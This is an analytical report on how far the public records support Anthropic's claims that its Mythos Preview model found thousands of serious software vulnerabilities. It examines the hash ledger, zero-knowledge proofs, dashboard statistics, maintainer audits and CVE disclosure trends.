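These changes can make an old commitment harder to check. In June, Garrity recorded the flaw in the publishing software Ghost under one identifier, but the November dashboard lists it under another. The identifier is part of the hashed form, so the two entries should have different hashes. Anthropic may simply have merged duplicate findings, but someone who saved the June hash would still need the June form to check it.

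### Why the date needs an outside witness

A developer could wait for someone else to publish a flaw, then write a report about it and claim to have committed to that report months earlier. To rule this out, outsiders need to know when the developer published the hash.

In May, Anthropic said the ledger could prove both that a finding existed and when it was committed. According to the November dashboard, however, "Date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date when Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An entry dated March could therefore have a hash computed in October. There may be an innocent reason, such as adding old findings to a new system, but outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the date.

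Dates matter most when two parties may have found the same flaw. Garrity found entries where a patch seemed older than Anthropic's report, including one for Temporal, a tool for running automated business processes. If an outsider had recorded Anthropic's hash before the patch came out, Anthropic could prove that it already had its write-up, which it can't do with a date from its own records.

An independent timestamp would solve this with little effort. The developer can either send the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time, or post it somewhere the developer can't edit, such as a public blockchain or an archived mailing list. The timestamp proves that the document existed by that time.

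On 23 May, the ledger's second day, Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith described Anthropic's new dashboard on a public security mailing list and noted that it had up to 1,611 entries. His message is good outside evidence of the ledger's size on that date, but not of which commitments it contained, because he did not copy the hashes.

Anthropic already publishes a single hash for the data behind each dated version of the dashboard. If those data include the full ledger, an independent timestamp on that hash would show that every entry existed by that time, so Anthropic would not have to timestamp thousands of entries separately. The April hashes are easier to date than most ledger entries because they appeared in a prominent post that any reader could save.

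### What an opened commitment leaves open

Even a perfect commitment with a reliable date proves only that the developer had a certain document by a certain time. The flaw it describes could still be a false alarm. The severity ratings in the document are opinions, and hashing them makes them harder to change later but no more accurate.

The document could also describe someone else's discovery. Anthropic's form has no field for the model that found the flaw, the prompts, or any human help, so opening an entry does not show that Mythos Preview found it rather than another Claude model. Anthropic could improve on this by adding a hash of each run's log and publishing the log after the patch. A dishonest developer could still forge a log, but it would have to do so before knowing which details outsiders would check.

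A developer can also mislead people by choosing which commitments to open. Suppose it commits to 1,000 suspected flaws, 50 turn out to be real, and it opens only those 50. Every opened document would be correct, but 95% of the original suspicions would have been wrong. Outsiders can catch this only if they know the total number of commitments and what happened to the unopened ones. The ledger is better than the April post here because it keeps withdrawn entries visible. Most of its entries are still unopened, many of them only because they are waiting for a patch or for the disclosure window to close.

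### Proving that an exploit works without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. A developer could use one to prove that it knows an input that makes a particular program fail in a dangerous way, which a hash commitment cannot prove.

The software company Trail of Bits began work on such proofs with Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. According to Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), the project was planned to last four years and was funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aimed to let researchers and software companies deal with each other without relying on trust.

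*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a proof works. A tool translates the program's source code into instructions for a simple imaginary processor. It then builds a circuit, a very long list of arithmetic operations that checks a run of the program. The circuit accepts only if each step follows correctly from the one before and a security error occurs. The prover supplies the secret exploit, and the protocol convinces the verifier, without revealing it, that the circuit accepted it.

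The team tested the tool on old versions of three real programs with known flaws. GRIT converts images for the Game Boy. FFmpeg is the video library in which Mythos Preview later found a different flaw. The third program, OpenSSL, contained Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. The table gives the results on a machine with 128 processor cores.

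| Program | Size of code (instructions) | Length of run (steps) | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These results were a large advance over TinyRAM, an earlier system that researchers had tested only on programs with fewer than 1,200 instructions, according to Cuéllar and colleagues. But the computation needed rises quickly with the length of the run because the circuit has to check every step. According to the slides *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (2021), performance depends on the number of multiplications (or their logical equivalent) in the circuit. GRIT needed about 27 million and OpenSSL about 17 billion.

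The FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found would probably be much harder to prove than the older one. An attacker has to build a video frame with 65,536 separate slices before the error occurs. If each slice took only 100 steps to process, the run would need more than 6.5 million steps, about five times as many as Heartbleed required. Better tools could reduce the computation needed, but browsers and operating systems are far larger than anything in the table. Some of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits also depend on the precise timing of parallel operations, and *Cheesecloth* does not support concurrent memory operations.

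The tool also required experts to prepare the code. The team divided FFmpeg's code into parts by hand to make the proof efficient, and marked which data in OpenSSL's code were secret and where they could leak. The proofs reveal the kind of error and an upper limit on the length of the run. They also reveal which program is vulnerable, because the verifier has to know what code the circuit represents. Anthropic keeps the program's name secret until the disclosure window closes, so in this respect a hash reveals less to attackers.

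*Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) works from the compiled program without its source code, which would suit commercial software whose source is private. Its tool targets the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices. Cuéllar and colleagues report that the tool's tests covered hacking-competition exploits that ran for up to 51,000 processor cycles.

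Green and colleagues produce non-interactive proofs, which a developer could publish for anyone to check. In the *Cheesecloth* tests, the prover and verifier had to exchange messages, and the resulting proof convinces only the verifier who took part. To support a public claim this way, a developer would have to repeat the exchange with every sceptic or find a verifier the sceptics trusted.

A proof may also fall short of showing that an attack would work. *Antiproof* (2026) separates a proof of vulnerability, which shows a security error in an isolated test, from a proof of exploitability, which shows an attack on a realistic, deployed system. For example, a program might read one byte outside its permitted memory without giving an attacker anything useful. The FFmpeg proof is a proof of vulnerability because it shows that a file causes a memory error, but not that an attacker could use the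 error to take control of a computer.

The gap is smaller for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, because a blockchain such as Ethereum defines exactly what every instruction does. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that a prover could reveal the state of the accounts before and after an attack while hiding the transactions in between. The proof would show that the same transactions would drain the money on the real blockchain, provided its state had not changed.

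In principle, a developer could combine the two methods and prove that the file behind a published hash contains a working exploit. That would rule out an empty file, but it wouldn't show that a model had found the flaw, or even that the flaw was new. Cuéllar and colleagues, for example, built their OpenSSL proof from one of the original Heartbleed exploits, which had been public for years.

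## What do the published records of Mythos Preview's findings show?

When Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, people had checked very few of them. Anthropic based the claim on the model's own ratings and on 198 reports reviewed by outside contractors. Later records suggest that the model had found thousands of serious flaws but often rated flaws too highly. The totals also depend heavily on who decides what counts as a vulnerability.

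### The 198 reports behind "thousands"

Carlini and colleagues compared the contractors' severity ratings with the model's. The two matched exactly in 89% of the 198 reports and were no more than one level apart, such as high and critical, in 98%. The team reasoned that if the ratings agreed as often for the remaining findings, those would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

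Anthropic sorted its findings and sent the most severe ones to the contractors, so the 198 reports were not a random sample. A random sample of that size would have been large enough to represent all the findings, because chance would rarely have moved the 89% by more than four or five percentage points. Choosing by severity could have biased the result in either direction, because the model's highest ratings could be its most reliable or its most inflated.

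Anthropic also hired the contractors, which made them less independent than a maintainer or a rival company would be. They still had good reason to be careful, since maintainers would see their mistakes. If they saw the model's rating before choosing their own, it may have influenced them.

Agreement on severity also shows little about how often the model raised false alarms, which was the complaint in Schneier on Security. The 98% figure implies that the sample contained almost no false alarms, because a nonexistent flaw has no severity to agree on. Yet in Anthropic's larger review, published in May, 9.4% of the findings were false. At that rate, about 19 of the 198 reports would have been false alarms, and at most 91% of the ratings could have been within one level. Either the first reports contained unusually few false alarms, or Anthropic had left out the reports that the contractors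 rejected.

### The larger review in May

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those. Nearly all the reviewers came from the six outside firms, and Anthropic assessed a small number of findings itself. According to Anthropic, 1,587 of the 1,752 assessed findings were real, and 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) were both real and of high or critical severity.

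The reviewers therefore downgraded 493 of the real flaws, or 31%, to medium or low. In April, the contractors had disagreed with the model's severity rating by any amount in only 11% of 198 reports. The model did much worse in May, even though the May measure was more lenient in one respect, counting a flaw that moved from critical to high as confirmed, so the April reports were a poor guide to the rest.

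The claim of "thousands" still holds despite this. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would turn out to be high or critical. This assumes that reviewers would confirm the 4,450 findings still waiting for review at the same rate. At half that rate, the total would still be about 2,500, and it would pass 2,000 even if reviewers confirmed only a quarter of the remaining findings. These estimates cover only open-source software, while the April claim also included flaws in commercial products.

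Much less was known about the other 16,817 findings, which the model had rated medium or low. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* puts the number of reviewed findings of all severities at 1,900. That leaves about 150 reviews for the medium and low findings, covering fewer than one in a hundred of them.

### The dashboard's totals

Anthropic began publishing running totals on 22 May. The table shows them at three dates. The August column contains only the figures that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity quoted in an audit of that month's update.

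| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | – | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | – | 6,009 |
| True positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | – | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | – | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
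| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| CVE and GitHub identifiers | 88 | 462 | 733 |

Anthropic's totals for reported findings, acknowledged findings and findings sent without review all fell in the month after 2 October. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to duplicate its other findings, along with some that it had withdrawn. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that lowered its own numbers. The earlier columns may also contain duplicates, so the table gives only a rough idea of growth.

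The November totals also include findings from newer Mythos models and other Claude models, and they go back to 1 November 2025. The search Anthropic described in May began three months later, in February 2026, with an early version of Mythos Preview. The total grew by nearly 15,000 candidates between May and November, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them Mythos Preview found.

A candidate is also a very loose unit, because Anthropic counts every distinct crash and every suspicion that a model wrote down.

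### What "valid" means

The outside firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, but the number of new flaws to fix may be smaller. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody else had already reported the flaw, or if the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the project never promised to resist that kind of attack. Anthropic adds that a firm may sometimes have judged a finding wrongly, and it recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure.

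The firms had confirmed over 4,000 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of these must be duplicates or already known flaws, and Anthropic has yet to report many others.

The 94.2% true positive rate doesn't describe most of the reports maintainers receive, because 3,225 of the 5,087 sent by November (63%) had not gone through the firms. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors would validate every report before Anthropic sent it, and they promised to announce any relaxation of this rule in advance. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without this check, which it said maintainers had asked for. Mythos Preview had rated only 175 of them high or critical. In the November dashboard, such requests are no longer the only reason given for skipping the outside check.

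The 629 patches are firmer evidence, because a maintainer took each report seriously enough to change the code. They make up 12% of the reported findings, up from 6% in May. But the number depends heavily on who has to write the patch. According to Anthropic's May update, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those companies had their own staff fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A low patch count is therefore weak evidence against Mythos Preview, and a high count would not by itself show that it was better than a public model.

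The 733 identifiers consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. They don't match flaws one to one, because a flaw can have both a CVE record and an advisory, or even two CVE numbers. One FreeBSD flaw that let an ordinary user take control of the machine has two. Anthropic also counts identifiers for flaws that have no patch yet, which is one reason the total can exceed the number of patches.

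Outsiders could look up fewer than half of the CVE records. The November page named about 95 of them, and 37 of those were for three projects: the wolfSSL cryptography library, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. So the public list is better evidence of what Claude models can do with a few well-known programs written largely in C and C++ than with software in general.

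### VulnCheck's audits

VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other people's data are unreliable. Its audits are still useful because they rely on public records that anyone can check.

In its audit of 15 April, VulnCheck set out to count the published CVE records that could be traced to Anthropic's work. It searched the whole CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and read all 75 records it found. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, or in other companies' software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or collaborators, and VulnCheck could tie only one of them, the FreeBSD record, to Project Glasswing.

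Firefox accounted for 28 of the 40 records. Mozilla published 22 of those on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff first had access to Mythos Preview, so an older model must have found those flaws. The other 12 records were for flaws in wolfSSL, FreeBSD, OpenSSL and the web server NGINX. VulnCheck attributed ten records to a joint programme with the security firm Calif, but its own table credits the programme with only nine.

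VulnCheck ran the search eight days after the announcement, when nearly all the findings were still secret, and the search could not find flaws whose records leave out Anthropic's name. The result shows how little outsiders could confirm at that point, not that Mythos Preview had found only one flaw.

By June, Anthropic had its own public record, but its ledger and dashboard did not match. Garrity counted 27 fixed findings in the ledger, while the dashboard reported 88 published advisories. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the discovery of the vulnerabilities but found "something fishy" in the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

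The mismatch was larger after the August update. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but Garrity found only 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, while the ledger contained 82 CVE numbers. The corresponding figures for GitHub advisories were 49 and 77.

Much of this may have an innocent explanation. Because the disclosure window often closes 45 days after the patch, a patched flaw could appear in the totals well before outsiders can identify it in the ledger. An issuer can also assign a CVE number before it publishes the record, which might explain the shorter list. Anthropic's notes on its later updates cover changed dates, duplicates and withdrawn findings, but they do not explain the difference between 421 and 202. Until Anthropic reconciles the two numbers, outsiders can trace only the smaller one to individual entries.

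Some of Garrity's calculations are too harsh. He wrote that only 0.8% of the findings had been fixed, but he divided the 202 fixes by all 26,153 candidates, most of which nobody had reported to a maintainer. The 202 fixes are about 9% of the 2,298 ledger entries marked as reported or fixed.

Garrity also doubted the 91.4% true positive rate because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixes. This is weak evidence of false alarms, because some withdrawals may only reflect edits to an entry, and many of the unfixed flaws were still waiting for a fix.

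A stronger criticism concerns credit for the fixes. Garrity identified 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In its glossary, Anthropic now counts a finding as patched only if the patch came after the report, so these 18 should not be among the 629. They can still count as valid, since the true positive rate includes flaws that were already known.

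### Who decides the severity?

Garrity's September audit also compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers'. Among findings that had both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The gap matters because Anthropic's main claim was about serious flaws.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model rates a flaw before hearing from the maintainer and doesn't know each project's rules. Two projects can reasonably rate the same kind of error differently, because a crash in a program that runs for a few seconds on a laptop is a nuisance, but the same crash in a server that thousands of people depend on could be serious. Garrity likewise suspected that the model was giving generic ratings. He complained that Anthropic did not publish the separate scores behind each rating, such as how much access an attacker needs. Those scores would show where the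 raters disagreed.

Anthropic's choice of which findings to report could also widen the gap. It prioritizes flaws with high ratings, so most of the flaws that maintainers see start near the top of the scale, where ratings have more room to fall than to rise. Maintainers may also prefer lower ratings for flaws in their own software. Even if both effects are small, the 40-point gap can't be attributed to the model's error alone.

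The outside firms agreed with the model much more often. By November, Anthropic had published a comparison of Claude's and the firms' severity ratings for 1,868 findings. Each row of the table covers the findings that Claude gave one severity rating and shows how the firms rated them.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
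| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The ratings matched exactly in 88% of cases, almost the same as the 89% reported in April. But of the 302 flaws Claude rated critical, the most serious category, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%, and usually lowered the rest to high. They raised 19 others to critical, for a total of 189. The April estimate of "over a thousand more" critical flaws therefore has much weaker support than the claim about high-severity ones.

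Even the 88% is probably too favourable. In the table, the firms lowered only 4% of Claude's high and critical ratings to medium or low, compared with 31% of the real flaws in the May review. This is probably because the table includes only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Since Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, many that the firms downgraded are probably still in the queue and missing from the comparison. The May review also favoured highly rated findings, but it did not drop findings for being downgraded.

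### What curl's maintainers found

The curl project provides the best first-hand account of receiving these reports. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, signed a contract in the spring for access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but never received it. Someone who had access ran the model on curl's code and sent him a report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one after several hours of work. Three of the others were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already explained. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought these were well explained, with hardly any false positives.

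Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools curl had used before. In the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVE records. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software.

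AISLE offered a similar explanation for the single flaw, according to SecurityWeek. It said that curl's easy bugs were long gone and the remaining ones were in old or easily forgotten parts of the code. AISLE sells a competing scanner, and its tool had found some of those earlier bugs.

But curl still had many undiscovered flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 more, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since the start of the year. Some of the flaws found after the May scan may have been in newer code, but it is unlikely that all of them were, so the scan probably missed some that other people and tools later found.

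The scan was also much smaller than the searches Anthropic described in April. Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times to search OpenBSD, and each copy of the model could run the program to test suspected bugs. The curl report describes a single review led by a person, in which copies of the model read files in parallel and the reviewer checked each suspected bug against the source code. Stenberg's result is good evidence of what maintainers could expect from one such scan, but weaker evidence of the most the model can do.

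Only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Most of the others are probably logic errors, which are harder to confirm automatically. The May report found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl.

Curl's second experience with Anthropic shows how much depends on the definition of a vulnerability. In late October, the project joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source software for flaws. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first email arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic had rated one medium and 44 low. He does not think Anthropic says which model it uses, so these findings may not come from Mythos Preview.

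The maintainers accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but the curl project considered the problem a vulnerability in 11% of the 45. The 91% figure is close to the true positive rates on Anthropic's dashboard. The outside firms may apply a stricter test than whether a problem is real, but the dashboard could show a high rate even if a maintainer rejected most of the vulnerabilities.

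The figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its standard and now treats more of the unlikely or far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. But it classed 80% of this batch as ordinary bugs, compared with only about 43% of the reports it received earlier in 2026. Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but thought bugs were labelled as vulnerabilities far too readily. He added that curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

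### Firefox and Cloudflare

According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. At that time, the dashboard listed only 97 patches across the 281 open-source projects covered by Anthropic's reports, so the Firefox fixes cannot all be in that total.

The size of the software accounts for some of the difference from curl. Curl has about 176,000 lines of code, while Firefox has many millions and runs code from any website its user visits. Much of Firefox is also written in languages that allow memory errors, which automatic tools can confirm. Mozilla had a paid security team to handle the results, and it had already worked with Anthropic on the flaws that Opus 4.6 found.

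Earlier AI scanning cannot explain the whole difference between the Firefox and curl results, because AI tools had already searched both programs. Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than Opus 4.6 had found there earlier. This is more impressive than finding many flaws in a program nobody had examined before, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the model, because the second search may also have covered more code or used more attempts.

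The 271 flaws in Firefox are stronger evidence than 271 unconfirmed candidates would be, because Mozilla accepted and fixed them. But the figure doesn't give a success rate, because it doesn't include the total number of reports Mozilla received. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

Cloudflare's result is harder to compare with either. According to Anthropic, the company found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team also considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's account includes neither rate. Its staff could decide for themselves what counted as a bug, and they knew how each system worked, which probably made their judgements more accurate than an outside firm's. But because the search was internal, there is no public list of reports like curl's, where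 an outsider can look up all 45 claims and see why the maintainers rejected 40 of them.

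## Did the model raise the number of disclosed vulnerabilities?

Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities rose steeply in the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI counted about 1,550 CVE records of high or critical severity from 21 large companies and open-source projects in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly total before the announcement. The July total was about 2,500, or five times the earlier peak.

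Epoch AI limited its count to well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Oracle, Mozilla and the Linux project, to exclude unreliable reports from less reputable sources. For GitHub, it counted only flaws in the company's own products, not the records that GitHub issues for other people's open-source code. These limits make the series a better guide to new discoveries than a count of all records would be, but less representative of software in general, because about half of the 21 organisations were Glasswing partners by the end of May or belonged to one.

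An earlier page by Epoch AI put the June total at more than 3.5 times the previous record. The two pages differ because databases amend and rescore their entries after publication, which had raised the highest monthly total before the announcement from about 440 to about 490. The June total of 1,550 is about 3.5 times the original figure and 3.2 times the revised one.

Both pages say that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, but that more people may also have been looking for bugs. A rise after April fits Anthropic's account of the model, but doesn't show that the model caused it, because several other things changed in the same months and some of those changes had started earlier.

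### Growth before the announcement

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecasts how many CVE records issuers will publish each year. Jerry Gamblin, a member of its forecasting team, reports in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) that issuers published 20,293 records from January to April, 46.3% more than the 13,873 forecast. The count was already 28% above the forecast in January, before Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos Preview, and 62% above it in March. About two-thirds of the excess records came out before April.

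Most of the excess seems to come from better cataloguing. GitHub issued 4,313 records in the four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that had never had one. VulnCheck, the company whose audits of Anthropic appear above, assigns numbers to flaws that no other issuer has claimed, and it went from 26 records to 837. Together the two issued 4,339 more records than in early 2025. That is about two-thirds of the 6,420 excess, so Gamblin overstates their share by attributing nearly all of it to them.

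Daily counts can be just as misleading. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic's announcement, issuers published 485 records, one of the three largest spikes of the period. Gamblin traced the spike mainly to a batch of 164 from Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress plugins, along with 69 GitHub advisories and a Chrome update that fixed 60 flaws.

The 46.3% figure also depends on the forecast used, because sources give two different numbers for FIRST's February prediction for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median of 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Gamblin gives 43,757. His monthly forecasts add up to exactly that number, so it isn't a misprint, but he doesn't explain in his update why it is so much lower.

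The 46.3% excess applies only to the lower baseline. The published median for the year is 59,427, and a third of that is 19,809, so the actual count for January to April was 2% above the median's pace. If the first four months normally account for slightly less than a third of the year's total, as they do in Gamblin's monthly figures, the excess is about 8%. News reports have mixed up the two baselines. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) puts the 46.3% beside the 59,427 median, but a total 46.3% above that median would be about 87,000.

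The published median is the more sensible baseline. *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026) reports that issuers published more than 49,100 records in 2025, so a forecast of 43,757 would have meant an 11% fall in a total that had been growing for years. The early months of 2026 roughly matched the published median, which FIRST had forecast before Anthropic announced anything, but exceeded the lower forecast from January. Neither baseline supports crediting the growth before April to Mythos Preview.

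Backfilling would have had to speed up enormously to explain the number of records in the later months. In May, Gamblin wrote that "this is not a vulnerability explosion" and raised his forecast for October to 5,784 records. The actual number was 16,949, according to Lbath and colleagues.

### Other reasons for the rise

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of FIRST's mid-year update, lists several causes besides AI. Issuers were clearing backlogs, there was more software to search, and many open-source projects were getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

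More people were also searching for vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. People and teams who had never been credited before received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so most of these newcomers probably used public models or no AI at all. Publicity about Mythos Preview may have encouraged some of them to search, which would have raised the count even if they didn't use the model.

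The number of records also doesn't always track the number of flaws found. By Gamblin's count, Mozilla issued 176 records from January to April, but Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Many of those fixes must share a record or have none. Backfilling a record for an older flaw, meanwhile, raises the total even though nobody has found a new one.

### Comparing Glasswing firms with Chinese firms

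Comparing companies that had the model with companies that didn't is a better way to look for its effect. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes this comparison using all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries from China's national vulnerability database that have no CVE number. It assigns each flaw to the company whose product is affected, so a flaw that Google's researchers find in Apple's software counts for Apple.

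The treated group is 13 "Glasswing firms": the eleven launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of these firms could join the programme. Large Western companies are more like the partners, but Anthropic didn't name most of the other organisations it gave access to, so outsiders can't be sure which Western companies didn't have access.

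The method is called difference-in-differences. The Glasswing firms averaged about 29 disclosed vulnerabilities per firm per month before they had access and about 116 afterwards, 4.0 times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose from 157 a month to 193, a factor of 1.2. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms', something about the programme multiplied them by about 3.2.

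Mosk's main equation makes the comparison firm by firm and month by month, from October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β (Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Nᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities published for firm i in month t. αᵢ is the firm's usual level, included so that Microsoft's size isn't mistaken for an effect of the programme. δₜ covers anything that affects all firms in a given month, and εᵢₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ equals one for a Glasswing firm from the month it gets access and zero otherwise. β therefore measures how much faster the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did. The logarithm makes this a comparison of proportional growth, and adding 1 keeps months with no vulnerabilities in the data.

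Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which corresponds to a rise of about 120%, or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. This is smaller than the 3.2-fold increase in the totals above because the equation weights every firm equally, while Microsoft and Google accounted for two-thirds of the Glasswing firms' disclosures from June to September. A Poisson model, which works with the counts themselves, gives a 3.1-fold increase.

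The table shows how the estimate changes with the set-up. The first interval is Mosk's own, and the others follow from his standard errors.

| Set-up | β | Change in disclosures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, against Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% | +46% to +229% |
| Same, using a Poisson model | 1.136 | +211% | +75% to +454% |
| Same, allowing Glasswing firms their own trend since 2024 | 0.687 | +99% | +32% to +199% |
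| Same, with a separate effect from February 2026 | 0.486 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

### How solid is the estimate?

The main result doesn't depend on any one company. When Mosk left out each Glasswing firm in turn, β stayed between 0.691 and 0.872. Using only the 27 best-known Chinese firms lowered the estimated increase to about 90%. Mosk also tested a false start date one year before the programme began and found no effect, as expected.

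With only 13 treated firms, ordinary intervals may be too narrow. Mosk therefore also estimated the effect separately for each Glasswing firm and tested the average, which gave an interval of +40% to +242%. Most of his other methods give consistent results. One variant's interval extends below zero even though its p-value rounds to zero, and these two results are hard to reconcile.

The extra disclosures included serious flaws and more than one type of flaw. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. Memory errors roughly doubled, and so did flaws that are harder to confirm, such as missing permission checks. The firms don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of records that had waited more than three months barely changed.

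The comparison with Chinese firms has several weaknesses. One is that most of the firms publish few vulnerabilities, with an average of 0.6 a month each. In the main equation, a rise from zero to one counts the same as a rise from 29 to 59. The Poisson model avoids this problem and gives a larger estimate, which suggests that the problem did not create the result.

Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, and the Glasswing firms' disclosures would have looked higher by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this, and the Chinese total rose. But VulDB, an independent issuer responsible for 44% of the Chinese firms' CVE records, published unusually few of them from May to July, which probably inflated the gap between the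 two groups in those months.

The most important assumption is that disclosures from the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Mosk reports no significant difference between the groups before March, but his monthly estimates are noisy, and one is 0.48 below the February level. Over the longer period since January 2024, disclosures from the Glasswing firms were already growing about 1.8% a month faster than those from the Chinese firms. After allowing for that trend, the increase is still about 99%.

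### The model, the access or the publicity?

Mosk's estimate measures the effect of being a Glasswing firm rather than a Chinese one, which includes much more than the effect of Mythos Preview. Glasswing firms also had Anthropic's other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Chinese firms had to use domestic models, so the gap between the groups also includes the effect of American public models.

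Mosk tried to separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Opus 4.6 by adding an effect for the period after Opus 4.6's release. The increase he attributes to Mythos Preview then falls from 119% to 63%, with an interval that nearly reaches zero, and the increase attributed to Opus 4.6, which starts in February, is almost as large. This split probably attributes too much to Opus 4.6, because several partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. In the Poisson version of the analysis, nearly all of the increase is still attributed to Mythos Preview. The test also doesn't account for the public models released after April.

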